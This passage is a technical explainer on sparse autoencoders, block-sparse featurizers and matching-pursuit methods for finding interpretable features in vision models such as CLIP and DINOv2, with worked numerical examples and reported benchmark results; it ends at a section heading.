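# Sparse autoencoders and block-sparse alternatives for finding features in vision models

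## What counts as a feature inside a vision model

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and block-sparse featurizers break the internal numbers of a neural network into parts that a person might recognise. Here the networks are vision models, which take in an image and produce a label, a general-purpose numerical description, or another image. A vision model passes the image through a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. Nobody can read these intermediate numbers directly, so both methods treat them as sums of reusable parts, which they learn from many examples. Each part is a single direction in the space of those numbers for an SAE, and a small group of directions for a block-sparse featurizer.

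### Activations and tokens

An activation is the vector of d numbers that a layer produces for an image or a piece of one. The kind of piece depends on the architecture.

A convolutional network runs the same set of pattern detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures a layer's output as a cube of numbers, with two axes for position and a third for the channel, meaning the detector that produced each number. The numbers at one position form an activation, with one number per detector. Researchers usually call such a detector a neuron, so each neuron corresponds to one coordinate of the activation.

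In the vision transformer design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the model divides an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches of P by P pixels. A 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The layers then update all the vectors while letting information flow between them. The vector that belongs to a patch is its patch token, and by the late layers it describes the patch in the context of the whole image. One extra vector, the class token, does not start from any pixels and ends up as a summary of the image. In the "Base" size each token has 768 numbers, so a single layer yields 197 activation vectors for this image, or about 151,000 numbers. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025),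 in *Prisma*, a software toolkit for studying vision transformers, note that the two token types have distinct statistics, and they trained some of their SAEs on class tokens alone and others on patch tokens alone.

Five models, or families of models, come up repeatedly in this literature:

- InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is a convolutional network that, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* recounts, won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet contest. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.
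- CLIP learns by matching images to the text that accompanies them.
- DINOv2 is a vision transformer that learns from images without labels.
- DINOv3 is its successor.
- SDXL is a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step.

### Why single neurons make poor units

The simplest guess about an activation is that each coordinate stands for one thing, and sometimes this is right. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that fire for curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each responding to curves near its own orientation. The paper gives seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors. One is that the researchers could set the weights by hand, following their account of how the detectors work, and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

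The same network contains a neuron, 4e:55, that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues found no sign of a subtle property shared by all three. Images optimised to make the neuron fire showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and nothing in between. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. They make it hard to trace a computation through the network. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

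In a transformer, there is also no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of a patch token to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes layers where the architecture singles out the coordinate axes, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate, from layers where it does not. The main stream of vectors that runs through a transformer is of the second kind. If we apply an invertible linear transformation to those vectors and undo it in the weights that come next, the model behaves identically even though the coordinates are entirely different.

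Other directions may be easier for people to interpret than single neurons. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) argued in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* that the principal components of the activations in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, are a better basis for explanation than its neurons. Principal components are the orthogonal directions along which the activations vary most. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran the larger human study, *Local vs Distributed Representations*. They showed 560 people nine images that strongly activate a neuron or learned direction in ResNet50, another convolutional network, beside nine that barely activate it. Participants then chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating set. They were right 78.8% of the time for single neurons and 83.5% for directions learned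 by matrix factorisation, compared with 50% for guessing.

A participant can sometimes pass this test by noticing that one panel is all fish and the other all dogs. In a second experiment, Colin and colleagues therefore matched the object categories of the two panels as far as they could. Participants then chose correctly 76.2% of the time for neurons and 85.1% for learned directions. This gap was wider than in the first experiment, but the increase was not statistically significant. The advantage of learned directions was larger in deeper layers. Deleting a learned direction also lowered the model's score for the image more than deleting a neuron did, except in the earliest block of layers.

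This is decent evidence against treating neurons as features, but it has two limits. The study describes its measure as a loose proxy for interpretability, because grouping images correctly is not the same as understanding what they have in common. It also obtained each learned direction by taking the 300 images that most activate one neuron, factorising the activations into ten directions, and keeping the one that most often dominated. This compares a neuron with a cleaned-up version of itself, whereas a dictionary has to find directions for a whole layer, which is harder.

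### More features than dimensions

Polysemantic neurons have at least two possible causes. One is that the features are separated but lie along directions other than the coordinate axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest example, in which two features start on the two axes of a plane, one axis per neuron, and are then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the features remain at right angles, so reversing the rotation fully recovers both.

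The other cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to each other, so some of the feature directions must overlap, and reading one feature then picks up traces of others. The overlap can be small when d is large, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Olah and colleagues thought they had found an example of superposition in InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car detector, and the next spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell them apart.

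Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The network can fit more features when each is rare, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere.

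Shi and colleagues work through an arrangement of three features in two dimensions, labelled here only for illustration. "Ear" is the direction (1, 0), "stripes" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "shadow" is (−0.5, −0.87), so each pair is 120 degrees apart. An image patch with only stripes, at strength 2, has the activation x = (−1, 1.73). Reading the features back means taking the dot product of x with each direction, which gives −1, 2 and −1, and then setting negative values to zero (ReLU). The result is 0, 2 and 0, which is correct. If ear and stripes are both present at strength 1, the same procedure returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and x is the zero vector, which no method can distinguish from a patch with none of them.

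It is unclear how far this carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still described superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Under the definition Shi and colleagues adopt, the feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder must recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Superposition is hard to confirm partly because checking either condition requires knowing the features, which are unknown in a trained vision model.

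### The linear representation hypothesis

"Feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered counting only what people can understand, but that would exclude anything a model has found and people have not. They leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron", and conceded that this is slightly circular. A looser definition is enough for most purposes. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and a concept is a feature that a person can recognise and name.

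Under the linear representation hypothesis, the model represents each feature as a direction, and an activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value. This sum is linear in the feature values, though the values themselves can be arbitrarily nonlinear functions of the pixels. The main argument for the hypothesis is that most of a network's computation consists of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if that feature lies along a direction.

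The toy networks do not test this hypothesis, because they combine their features through a linear map by construction. They show that features can be packed together if linearity is assumed. Elhage and colleagues also note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what we take the features to be, which makes the hypothesis somewhat hard to pin down. Block methods challenge its stricter version, in which each feature has one direction.

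If the hypothesis holds, finding the features becomes a problem with a long history in signal processing, dictionary learning. Write

x ≈ zD

where D, the dictionary, is a matrix with one direction (an atom) in each row, and z, the code, lists how much of each atom to use. In the example above D has three rows of two numbers, and the striped patch has the code z = (0, 2, 0). That code is not the only one that works. The three directions sum to zero, so z = (1, 3, 1) gives exactly the same x, as do infinitely many others. Whenever there are more atoms than dimensions the equation alone leaves the code undetermined, and the extra demand that z be sparse, with few nonzero entries, is what selects (0, 2, 0). Real dictionaries are much larger. For CLIP and DINO activations of 768 numbers, Joseph and colleagues used 49,152 atoms.

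In practice D is also unknown, so the method has to find the dictionary and codes together by making zD as close as possible to x over a large set of activations. This objective doesn't measure whether people can interpret the atoms. A dictionary can reconstruct activations well from atoms that match no concept, so the hope that sparse parts will also be meaningful needs separate evidence.

### From natural images to sparse autoencoders

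That hope goes back to neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied a sparse coding algorithm to photographs of natural scenes. The algorithm used no labels and only had to reconstruct the images from few parts. According to *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), it arrived at small, localised, oriented edge patterns like those that drive cells in the primary visual cortex. The result supported the idea that brains code sensory data efficiently, and it launched dictionary learning as a field.

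Interpretability researchers later applied the same tools to network activations. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used non-negative matrix factorisation to split GoogLeNet's activations on a single image into a few groups, which explained only that image. Later methods, including ACE (2019), ICE (2021) and CRAFT (2023), looked for concepts across many images. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular through work on language models, came next.

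Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write all four methods as one problem, minimising the distance between the activations and zD, with different restrictions on z and D. ACE uses k-means clustering, so each activation gets exactly one atom, with coefficient 1. They class ICE as principal component analysis, where the atoms must be at right angles, so there cannot be more atoms than dimensions. Its codes are not sparse. CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which requires every entry of z and D to be zero or positive. That suits convolutional networks whose layers end in a ReLU, because their activations are never negative, but it does not apply to activations that can be negative. An SAE limits how many entries of z may be nonzero and trains a small network to compute z from x in one pass. It can be trained in batches with standard deep learning methods, so it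 can handle far more data than the older methods, which usually solve an optimisation problem over the activations.

### Two comparisons

Every method in that list describes an activation as a weighted sum of single directions. An SAE is one of several such methods, so the question of what works best in vision is two questions.

If researchers treat features as directions, they can test whether an SAE finds better directions than clustering or matrix factorisation, and whether it finds the same ones when retrained. The human study of ResNet50 doesn't answer either question, because it compared directions with neurons and took its directions from CRAFT rather than an SAE.

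The other comparison is between single directions and groups of directions as the unit that counts as a feature. InceptionV1's curve detectors show why a single direction might not be enough. Orientation varies continuously around a circle, and the network covers it with a family of neurons that each respond to part of the range. These could be counted as many features or as one feature with an internal coordinate. An SAE, which models activations as x ≈ zD with single-direction atoms, treats them as many. A block-sparse featurizer can represent them as one, because it switches a group of b directions on or off together and lets the activation fall anywhere in the space they span. *Structuring Sparsity*, by Fel and colleagues, sets up the block-sparse featurizer so that it is an SAE when b = 1. This allows a fairly clean experiment in which b changes and the rest of the method stays the same.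 Comparing a block method with an SAE that also has a different encoder or training procedure gives much weaker evidence about the effect of blocks.

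## How a sparse autoencoder is trained on image activations

An SAE trains on the activations that a frozen vision model produces from images, and it needs no labels. Each training step encodes a batch of activations into sparse codes, decodes the codes back into activations, and adjusts the encoder and dictionary to bring the decoded activations closer to the originals. Most of this method comes from work on language models, so the usual settings may not suit images.

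### Collecting and normalising activations

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) trains an SAE on activations from ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that was fine-tuned to recognise 70 families of aircraft and then frozen. For each photograph, the network's last stage outputs a 7-by-7 grid of activations, each made up of 768 numbers. The SAE treats these 49 activations as separate examples, and its input does not record which photograph or position each one came from. The roughly 8,000 training photographs yield about 392,000 activations.

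Sharma then subtracted the mean training activation from every vector, so that the dictionary would not need atoms for a shared offset. Many researchers also rescale the activations. Squared error grows with the square of an activation's length, so the same proportional error counts four times as much on an activation that is twice as long. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled every activation from the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-4 to length 1. For vision models, Fel and colleagues standardised the activations element by element in *Archetypal SAE*, and in *Structuring Sparsity* Fel and colleagues scaled them to a length of about √d, which is 27.7 for 768 numbers. These choices have different effects. For instance, giving every activation exactly the same length discards any information in the lengths.

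### Encoding and decoding

The SAE computes three things for each activation x:

u = (x − c)W + β

z = σ(u)

x̂ = zD + c

The encoder matrix W has one column per atom and β holds one bias per atom, so u contains one number per atom, called its pre-activation. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero, which gives the sparse code z, and the decoder turns z into the reconstruction x̂. The encoder subtracts a learned offset vector c, and the decoder adds it back.

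Gao and colleagues initialize c to the geometric median of a sample of activations and give the atoms random directions. They initialize each column of W parallel to its atom, then let W and D change independently during training. In the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues released with Prisma, W and D each have about 37.7 million entries.

### One encoding by hand

Encoding takes a single pass, which causes problems when atoms overlap. Suppose x = (3, 1), the atoms are the unit vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and W still has its starting directions. If we ignore the offset and biases, the pre-activations are the inner products of x with the atoms, which are 3, 1 and 2.6.

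If the code keeps only the largest, the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the squared error is 1. We might expect a second atom to help. But the next largest pre-activation is 2.6, so the reconstruction becomes

3 × (1, 0) + 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.56, 2.08)

and the squared error rises to 1.56² + 1.08² = 3.6. Each inner product measures everything in x that lies along its atom. Since (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) point in similar directions, the sum counts the same content twice.

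Training can reduce this by adjusting the biases. Suppose every bias is −1.05 and σ sets negative values to zero. The pre-activations become 1.95, −0.05 and 1.55, so the middle atom becomes inactive, and the reconstruction is (2.88, 1.24), with a squared error of only 0.072. However, these biases also remove weak content. The activation (1, 0) matches the first atom exactly, but its pre-activations of 1, 0 and 0.6 all fall below zero when the biases are added, so its code is all zeros.

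Training can also turn the columns of W away from their atoms. With the columns (1, −0.75), (0, 1) and (0, 1.25), the pre-activations of x are 2.25, 1 and 1.25. Keeping the top two now gives 2.25 × (1, 0) + 1.25 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1), which is exact because the first column subtracts what the overlapping atom adds. However, the same columns reconstruct the activation (0, 1) poorly. The pre-activations are −0.75, 1 and 1.25, and the top two produce (0.75, 2), for a squared error of 1.56, compared with 0.64 for the original columns.

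I chose these numbers to suit one activation, but a real encoder must use the same W and β for every activation, so their values are a compromise. Methods such as matching pursuit avoid much of the double counting by choosing atoms one at a time and recomputing the inner products after each choice, which takes more steps.

### Four ways to make the code sparse

The original approach uses a ReLU, so that σ keeps every positive pre-activation, and adds an L1 penalty to the loss:

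loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The researcher chooses λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty, and the number of active atoms depends on that choice. A larger λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions.

The L1 penalty has two side effects. First, it makes the codes too small, an effect called shrinkage. If a single atom should have the coefficient 3, the loss for that atom is (3 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1 the code is 2.5, so the reconstruction is too small even though the SAE has found the right atom. Second, the SAE can lower the penalty without making the codes sparser. Making every atom ten times longer and every code ten times smaller cuts the penalty by 90% and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The usual fix is to rescale every atom to length 1 after each training step. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) describes an alternative in which the penalty weights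 each code by the length of its atom, so that lengthening the atoms and shrinking the codes no longer lowers the penalty.

TopK removes the penalty:

z = the k largest entries of u, with the rest set to zero

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK keeps exactly k atoms active for each activation, and nothing pushes their codes towards zero. Gao and colleagues still keep the atoms at length 1. They also remove the part of each gradient parallel to its atom, because that part would interact badly with Adam, their optimiser. The main weakness of TopK is that every activation gets the same k, whether the patch shows blank sky or a crowded street.

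Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this by pooling the choice over a batch of n activations:

Z = the n × k largest entries of U across the whole batch, with the rest set to zero

where U stacks the pre-activations of the batch and Z its codes. Now k fixes only the average. On GPT-2 Small the number of active atoms ranged from one to more than 80. The code for one activation would depend on the others in its batch, so after training Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold θ. They estimate it as the average, over many batches, of the smallest value that survived.

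JumpReLU has thresholds during training too:

zᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in z)

As *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) explains, each atom has its own learned threshold, which separates whether the atom is active from how strong it is. An active atom adds the same penalty at any strength, so the penalty doesn't shrink activations. But the count of nonzero entries changes in whole-number steps and has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate gradient near each threshold. Choosing λ to reach a given sparsity is also awkward. To match 16, 32 and 64 active atoms, Bussmann and colleagues needed λ values of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B, a larger language model.

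In general, a value of λ means little outside the run that used it, unlike a sparsity such as k = 32, which means the same thing everywhere. The right λ depends on the length of the activation vectors and on whether the penalty sums or averages the codes. Joseph and colleagues searched from 10⁻¹¹ to 1 for their L1 penalty, whereas Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, searched from 0.1 to 100.

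The choice of SAE variant affects reconstruction in vision, usually measured by R², the share of the activations' variance that the reconstructions account for. *Archetypal SAE* compares three variants on DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms and 90% of the code entries at zero. The ReLU version with an L1 penalty reached an R² of 83.9%, TopK 89.5% and JumpReLU 89.9%. We would expect ReLU's lower score if the L1 penalty shrinks the codes. The difference may not matter for every use. Olson and colleagues found little difference between classifiers trained on codes from ReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs (Gated SAEs use separate encoders to select atoms and to set their strengths).

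### Dead atoms

An atom is dead if it has stopped firing on every activation. An atom affects the loss only through its entry in the code, so if that entry is always zero, small changes to the atom or its encoder column don't affect the loss. The gradient is therefore zero and the atom stays dead. With TopK, this can happen to an atom that starts out only slightly too weak to be among the top k.

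Gao and colleagues count an atom as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their atoms died. They also cite a language-model SAE with 34 million atoms, of which only 12 million were alive. Dead atoms waste computation and make the reconstruction substantially worse, since the SAE uses far fewer atoms than its dictionary contains.

Their main remedy, apart from starting the encoder columns parallel to the atoms, is an auxiliary loss. It takes the error that the live atoms leave, e = x − x̂, and asks the dead atoms to reconstruct it. From the dead atoms it picks those with the largest pre-activations, typically 512, and decodes them to get ê. The full loss is

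‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. The extra term gives the chosen dead atoms a gradient towards whatever the live ones are missing, until some are strong enough to enter the code by themselves. It adds about 10% to the computing cost. With both remedies, only 7% of the atoms were dead in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, which had 16 million.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts the method to transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. But *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data, found that BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 15 active atoms kept many dead atoms despite the auxiliary loss. Most of these fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive, which suggests that training had settled into a poor solution.

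Vision researchers have also used other remedies for dead atoms. Joseph and colleagues added ghost gradients, a precursor to the auxiliary loss. Olson and colleagues raised λ gradually over the first 5% of training so that the sparsity penalty would not stop atoms from activating before they had learned something useful.

### Tokens, layers, width and data

The published vision runs differ in almost every setting:

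| Run | Activations | Atoms | Sparsity setting | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | CLIP and DINO, every layer; class tokens, patch tokens or both | 49,152 | L1, or k = 64 or 128 | 1 |
| Olson and colleagues | DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet; one image-level vector each | 8, 16 or 32 times d | L1 or gated, or k from 4 to 256 | 3 |
| Fel and colleagues, *Archetypal SAE* | DINOv2 and four other models; patch tokens or grid positions | 5 times d by default | five levels | 50 |
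| Fel and colleagues, *Structuring Sparsity* (b = 1) | DINOv3, final layer, patch tokens | 4,096 to 32,768 | k from 8 to 64 | 3 |
| Sharma | ConvNeXt-Tiny, last stage, grid positions | 8,192 | L1 | 100 |

**Class or patch tokens.** An SAE can be trained on class tokens or patch tokens, but only one trained on patch tokens can show where in the image an atom fires. Patch tokens also give far more data. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and each gives one class token. DINOv2 turns the same images into more than 250 million patch tokens, and the *Archetypal SAE* runs went through them 50 times. Joseph and colleagues trained their class-token SAEs on one pass, which is about 26 activations per atom. That is fewer tokens in total than the 10 million for which an atom must stay inactive before Gao and colleagues call it dead.

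An SAE trained on class and patch tokens together can use different numbers of atoms for each. After the first layer of CLIP, Prisma's combined SAE used about 1,111 atoms for an average token but only 40 for the class token. After the last layer, it used 1,405 for an average token and 1,189 for the class token.

**Layer.** In an early layer, the class token contains little information about the image, so an SAE has little to decompose. In Prisma's class-token SAEs with an L1 penalty, under 5% of the atoms were alive in each of the first four layers of CLIP, and nearly all were alive in the last two. Olson and colleagues likewise saw little activity in the early layers of DINOv2. Dead atoms in these layers may be due less to bad training than to a dictionary that is too wide for the layer.

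Joseph and colleagues report the opposite trend for patch tokens, with fewer live atoms in deeper layers, and suggest that information moves from the patches to the class token. This is less convincing, because the share of live atoms does not fall steadily. It is 45% in the second layer, 100% in the second-to-last, and 56% in the last. λ was also several hundred times larger in the second-to-last layer than in the last, and with λ varying this much between layers, it is hard to say how much of the pattern comes from CLIP.

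Position vectors can give patch tokens from the same place in different images a shared component unrelated to their content. Subtracting a separate mean for each position removes this component, which a single overall mean can't do because the component varies by position. A 14-by-14 grid needs 196 such means. Without this step, an SAE may use atoms to represent positions such as the top left corner. But the step also removes real regularities, such as that sky tends to be at the top of a photograph.

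Adding atoms almost always improves reconstruction, so R² can't be used to choose the dictionary's width. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary, with an atom for every possible activation, would reconstruct perfectly with k = 1 but explain nothing.

### How sparse vision codes are

Joseph and colleagues found that their vision SAEs were far less sparse than language ones. SAEs on GPT-2 Small use 12 to 74 atoms per token. Their CLIP SAEs used more than 500 per patch for a similar share of explained variance, and many layers exceeded 1,500. They also tested an SAE that someone else had trained on the image encoder of Kandinsky, an image generator. It had 122,631 active atoms per class token, yet people had used it successfully to steer generated images.

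They propose four explanations. Images may contain more information than text and lack the few very common and many rare items that make language compressible. Each patch also covers a large share of the input, since this CLIP model divides an image into about 50 tokens while GPT-2 handles 1,024. Class tokens may need many atoms because they summarise the whole image. The training methods were also developed for language and may not suit images.

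The second explanation includes a calculation that 500 atoms divided by the twentyfold difference in token count is 25, which is in the range for language. This might explain why a patch needs so many atoms, but I don't think it settles much, because anyone reading the code of one patch still has to read 500 of them.

Prisma's results give some support to the fourth explanation. On the class token in the last layer of CLIP, the L1 version used 386 atoms to explain 65% of the variance, while TopK used 64 to explain 84%. Here at least, much of the density came from the L1 training and not from the images. Density also depends on how much variance a researcher wants the SAE to explain. Most of the patch-token SAEs explained 99% with 750 to 1,000 atoms, but the one with the largest λ explained 72% with 89. But Joseph and colleagues still found atoms with several unrelated meanings in their TopK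 SAEs at k = 64 and 128, and they suspect that k should be higher. So it is still unclear how sparse a good vision code would be.

### Reconstructions that lower the model's loss

To check whether an SAE preserves the information a model uses, we can replace a layer's activations with their reconstructions, run the remaining layers, and measure the model's classification loss on ImageNet. This loss falls as the model gives more probability to the correct class. Joseph and colleagues found that using the reconstructions sometimes lowered the loss, although we would expect it to rise because the reconstructions discard information.

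Replacing CLIP's activations with reconstructions from the k = 64 class-token SAEs lowered the loss slightly from the eighth layer onwards, and the reduction grew with depth. In the last layer, the loss fell from 6.7622 to 6.7578. Setting the activations to zero instead raised it to 6.9086, so by the usual formula the SAE "recovers" 103% of the loss.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Assigning equal probability to ImageNet's 1,000 classes gives a loss of ln 1000 = 6.908, so the unmodified model's loss is only 0.146 better than chance, and the improvement of 0.0044 is about 3% of that. CLIP is a good classifier, but its loss would be this close to chance if its class probabilities were computed from cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, without scaling them up first.

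The DINO results are easier to interpret, because the unmodified loss is 1.885 and zeroing the activations raises it to about 7. Reconstructions lowered the loss in five of the twelve layers, at most to 1.869, a drop of just under 1%. They raised the loss by 0.05 to 0.12 in the first four layers.

Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes noise, but say the mechanism is unclear. Another possibility is that the SAE pulls activations towards what is typical of ImageNet images because it was trained on them, which would help with classifying ImageNet. Olson and colleagues raise a similar idea to explain why their classifiers sometimes did better when trained on SAE codes than on the original activations. If this is the reason, the improvement should shrink or vanish for an SAE trained on other images.

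## Other ways to learn directions, and whether they agree from run to run

Comparing SAEs with older dictionary learning methods helps distinguish the properties of a dictionary that come from the activations from those that come from the encoder, the optimiser or the random seed.

### One factorisation under different constraints

Let A be a matrix with one activation per row, and Z a matrix with the corresponding codes. Each method tries to bring ZD close to A under its own constraints (NMF stands for non-negative matrix factorisation):

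| Method | Codes | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | one atom per activation, with coefficient 1 | any atoms |
| PCA | any | atoms at right angles |
| NMF | zero or positive | entries zero or positive |
| Semi-NMF | zero or positive | any atoms |
| Convex NMF | zero or positive | each atom a weighted average of activations |
| K-SVD | at most k nonzero, of either sign | atoms of length 1 |
| SAE | few nonzero, zero or positive, from a one-pass encoder | any atoms, usually of length 1 |

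Semi-NMF and convex NMF both accept activations with negative entries, so Fel and colleagues used these two as the classical baselines in *Archetypal SAE*.

K-SVD extends k-means, which alternates between assigning each activation to its nearest atom and moving each atom to the mean of its activations. K-SVD first holds the dictionary fixed and finds a code of up to k atoms for each activation (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026, *DB-KSVD*). It then updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it collects the activations that use it, subtracts what the other atoms contribute, and replaces the atom with the direction that accounts for more of the remainder than any other. That direction is the remainder's first singular vector, hence the "SVD" in the name.

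Finding the codes is the hard part because choosing the best k atoms from a fixed dictionary is NP-hard. No known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, so all these methods approximate. An SAE approximates the codes with one matrix multiplication and a threshold.

### Choosing atoms one at a time

Matching pursuit is a slower approximation. It takes the inner product of x with every atom, picks the atom with the largest inner product, and subtracts that atom's contribution from x. It then repeats these steps on the remainder, called the residual.

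Take the earlier example with x = (3, 1) and the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The inner products are 3, 1 and 2.6. Keeping the largest two gave a squared error of 3.6, because the first and third atoms overlap. Matching pursuit does the following instead:

1. It picks (1, 0) with coefficient 3, which leaves the residual (0, 1).
2. The inner products of the residual with the three atoms are 0, 1 and 0.8, so it picks (0, 1) with coefficient 1, which leaves nothing.

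The code is (3, 1, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. The third atom's inner product fell from 2.6 to 0.8 because most of it came from the first atom's contribution, which had already been subtracted. A one-pass encoder never recomputes the inner products. The two hand-adjusted encoders from the earlier example each failed on one of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), but matching pursuit encodes both exactly.

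Each step also reduces the squared length of the residual by the square of the new coefficient, from 10 to 1 to 0 in the example. An extra step therefore never makes the reconstruction worse, whereas adding a second atom to the one-pass code did.

But matching pursuit is greedy, so it can miss good codes. The activation (2.2, 1.6) equals 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8). Its inner products with the atoms are 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6, so matching pursuit starts with (0.6, 0.8) at coefficient 2.6, which is too large. It then adds (1, 0) at 0.64, which leaves a squared error of 0.23 even though both atoms are right. Orthogonal matching pursuit would fix this case because it recomputes all the chosen coefficients after each pick.

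There is a mathematical guarantee for sparse recovery, but it is weak for dictionaries like these. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, called the coherence. Valentin and colleagues cite the result that a sparse code is unique, and that orthogonal matching pursuit finds it, if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

In the example μ = 0.8, so the bound is 1.125 and the guarantee covers only codes with a single atom. The same is true of the SAEs that Fel and colleagues trained on DINOv2, which had coherences from 0.56 to 0.84 but used about 200 atoms per code. Even with an ideally spread-out dictionary in 768 dimensions, the guarantee would cover only codes with up to about 15 atoms. Valentin and colleagues call coherence a "blunt instrument", since a single pair of similar atoms can determine it. The codes of real SAEs may still be right, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

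### The matching-pursuit SAE

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) argue that one-pass encoders favour dictionaries whose atoms are nearly at right angles, because one pass is only guaranteed to recover the code when the atoms barely overlap. If the model's features overlap, the SAE may not learn them.

Their alternative, MP-SAE, replaces the encoder with a fixed number of matching-pursuit steps and trains the dictionary by backpropagating through them. Without a separate encoder matrix, it has about half the parameters of a standard SAE of the same width. They trained it directly on images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared it with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. With 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE reconstructed the digits better than the others at every sparsity they tried. With k fixed at 10, it kept improving as the dictionary grew,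 while the others levelled off. The atoms it picked first tended to resemble whole digits, and later ones added pen strokes.

MP-SAE's atoms overlapped more than those of the other SAEs across the whole dictionary, but the atoms it used together for one image overlapped less. Similarly, in the three-atom example, (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with both other atoms, but matching pursuit encodes (3, 1) with the two that are at right angles to each other.

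The companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tests MP-SAE on the final layers of SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a standard vision transformer. SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from images paired with text. All the SAEs had 25 atoms per dimension and trained for 50 passes over ImageNet. MP-SAE had a higher R² than the standard SAEs at comparable sparsity on all four models. On DINOv2, MP-SAE was the only design whose reconstruction kept improving as k increased after training. TopK SAEs could get worse because their dictionaries had adapted to combinations of a particular number of atoms.

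*From Flat to Hierarchical* also includes a synthetic test with 20 known concepts, some of which are subtypes of others. Only MP-SAE recovered both the relations between types and subtypes and those among concepts at the same level, but it did worse when concepts at the same level overlapped heavily. The paper describes MP-SAE as likely to suit concepts arranged in a hierarchy and perhaps to suit others badly, not as a generally better SAE. Encoding with k atoms also takes k sequential rounds of selection instead of one.

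The encoder can also change what an atom appears to mean. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained BatchTopK SAEs on embeddings of images and captions. Almost every atom fired for only one of the two, yet many of the atoms' directions barely distinguished images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest that the selection step exaggerates small differences. If captions have slightly larger inner products with an atom than images do, the encoder may select that atom only for captions. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, MP-SAE had many more atoms that fired for both images and captions. Someone naming the atoms from their top examples would therefore describe the two dictionaries quite differently, partly because of how each method selects atoms.

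### Which method reconstructs best

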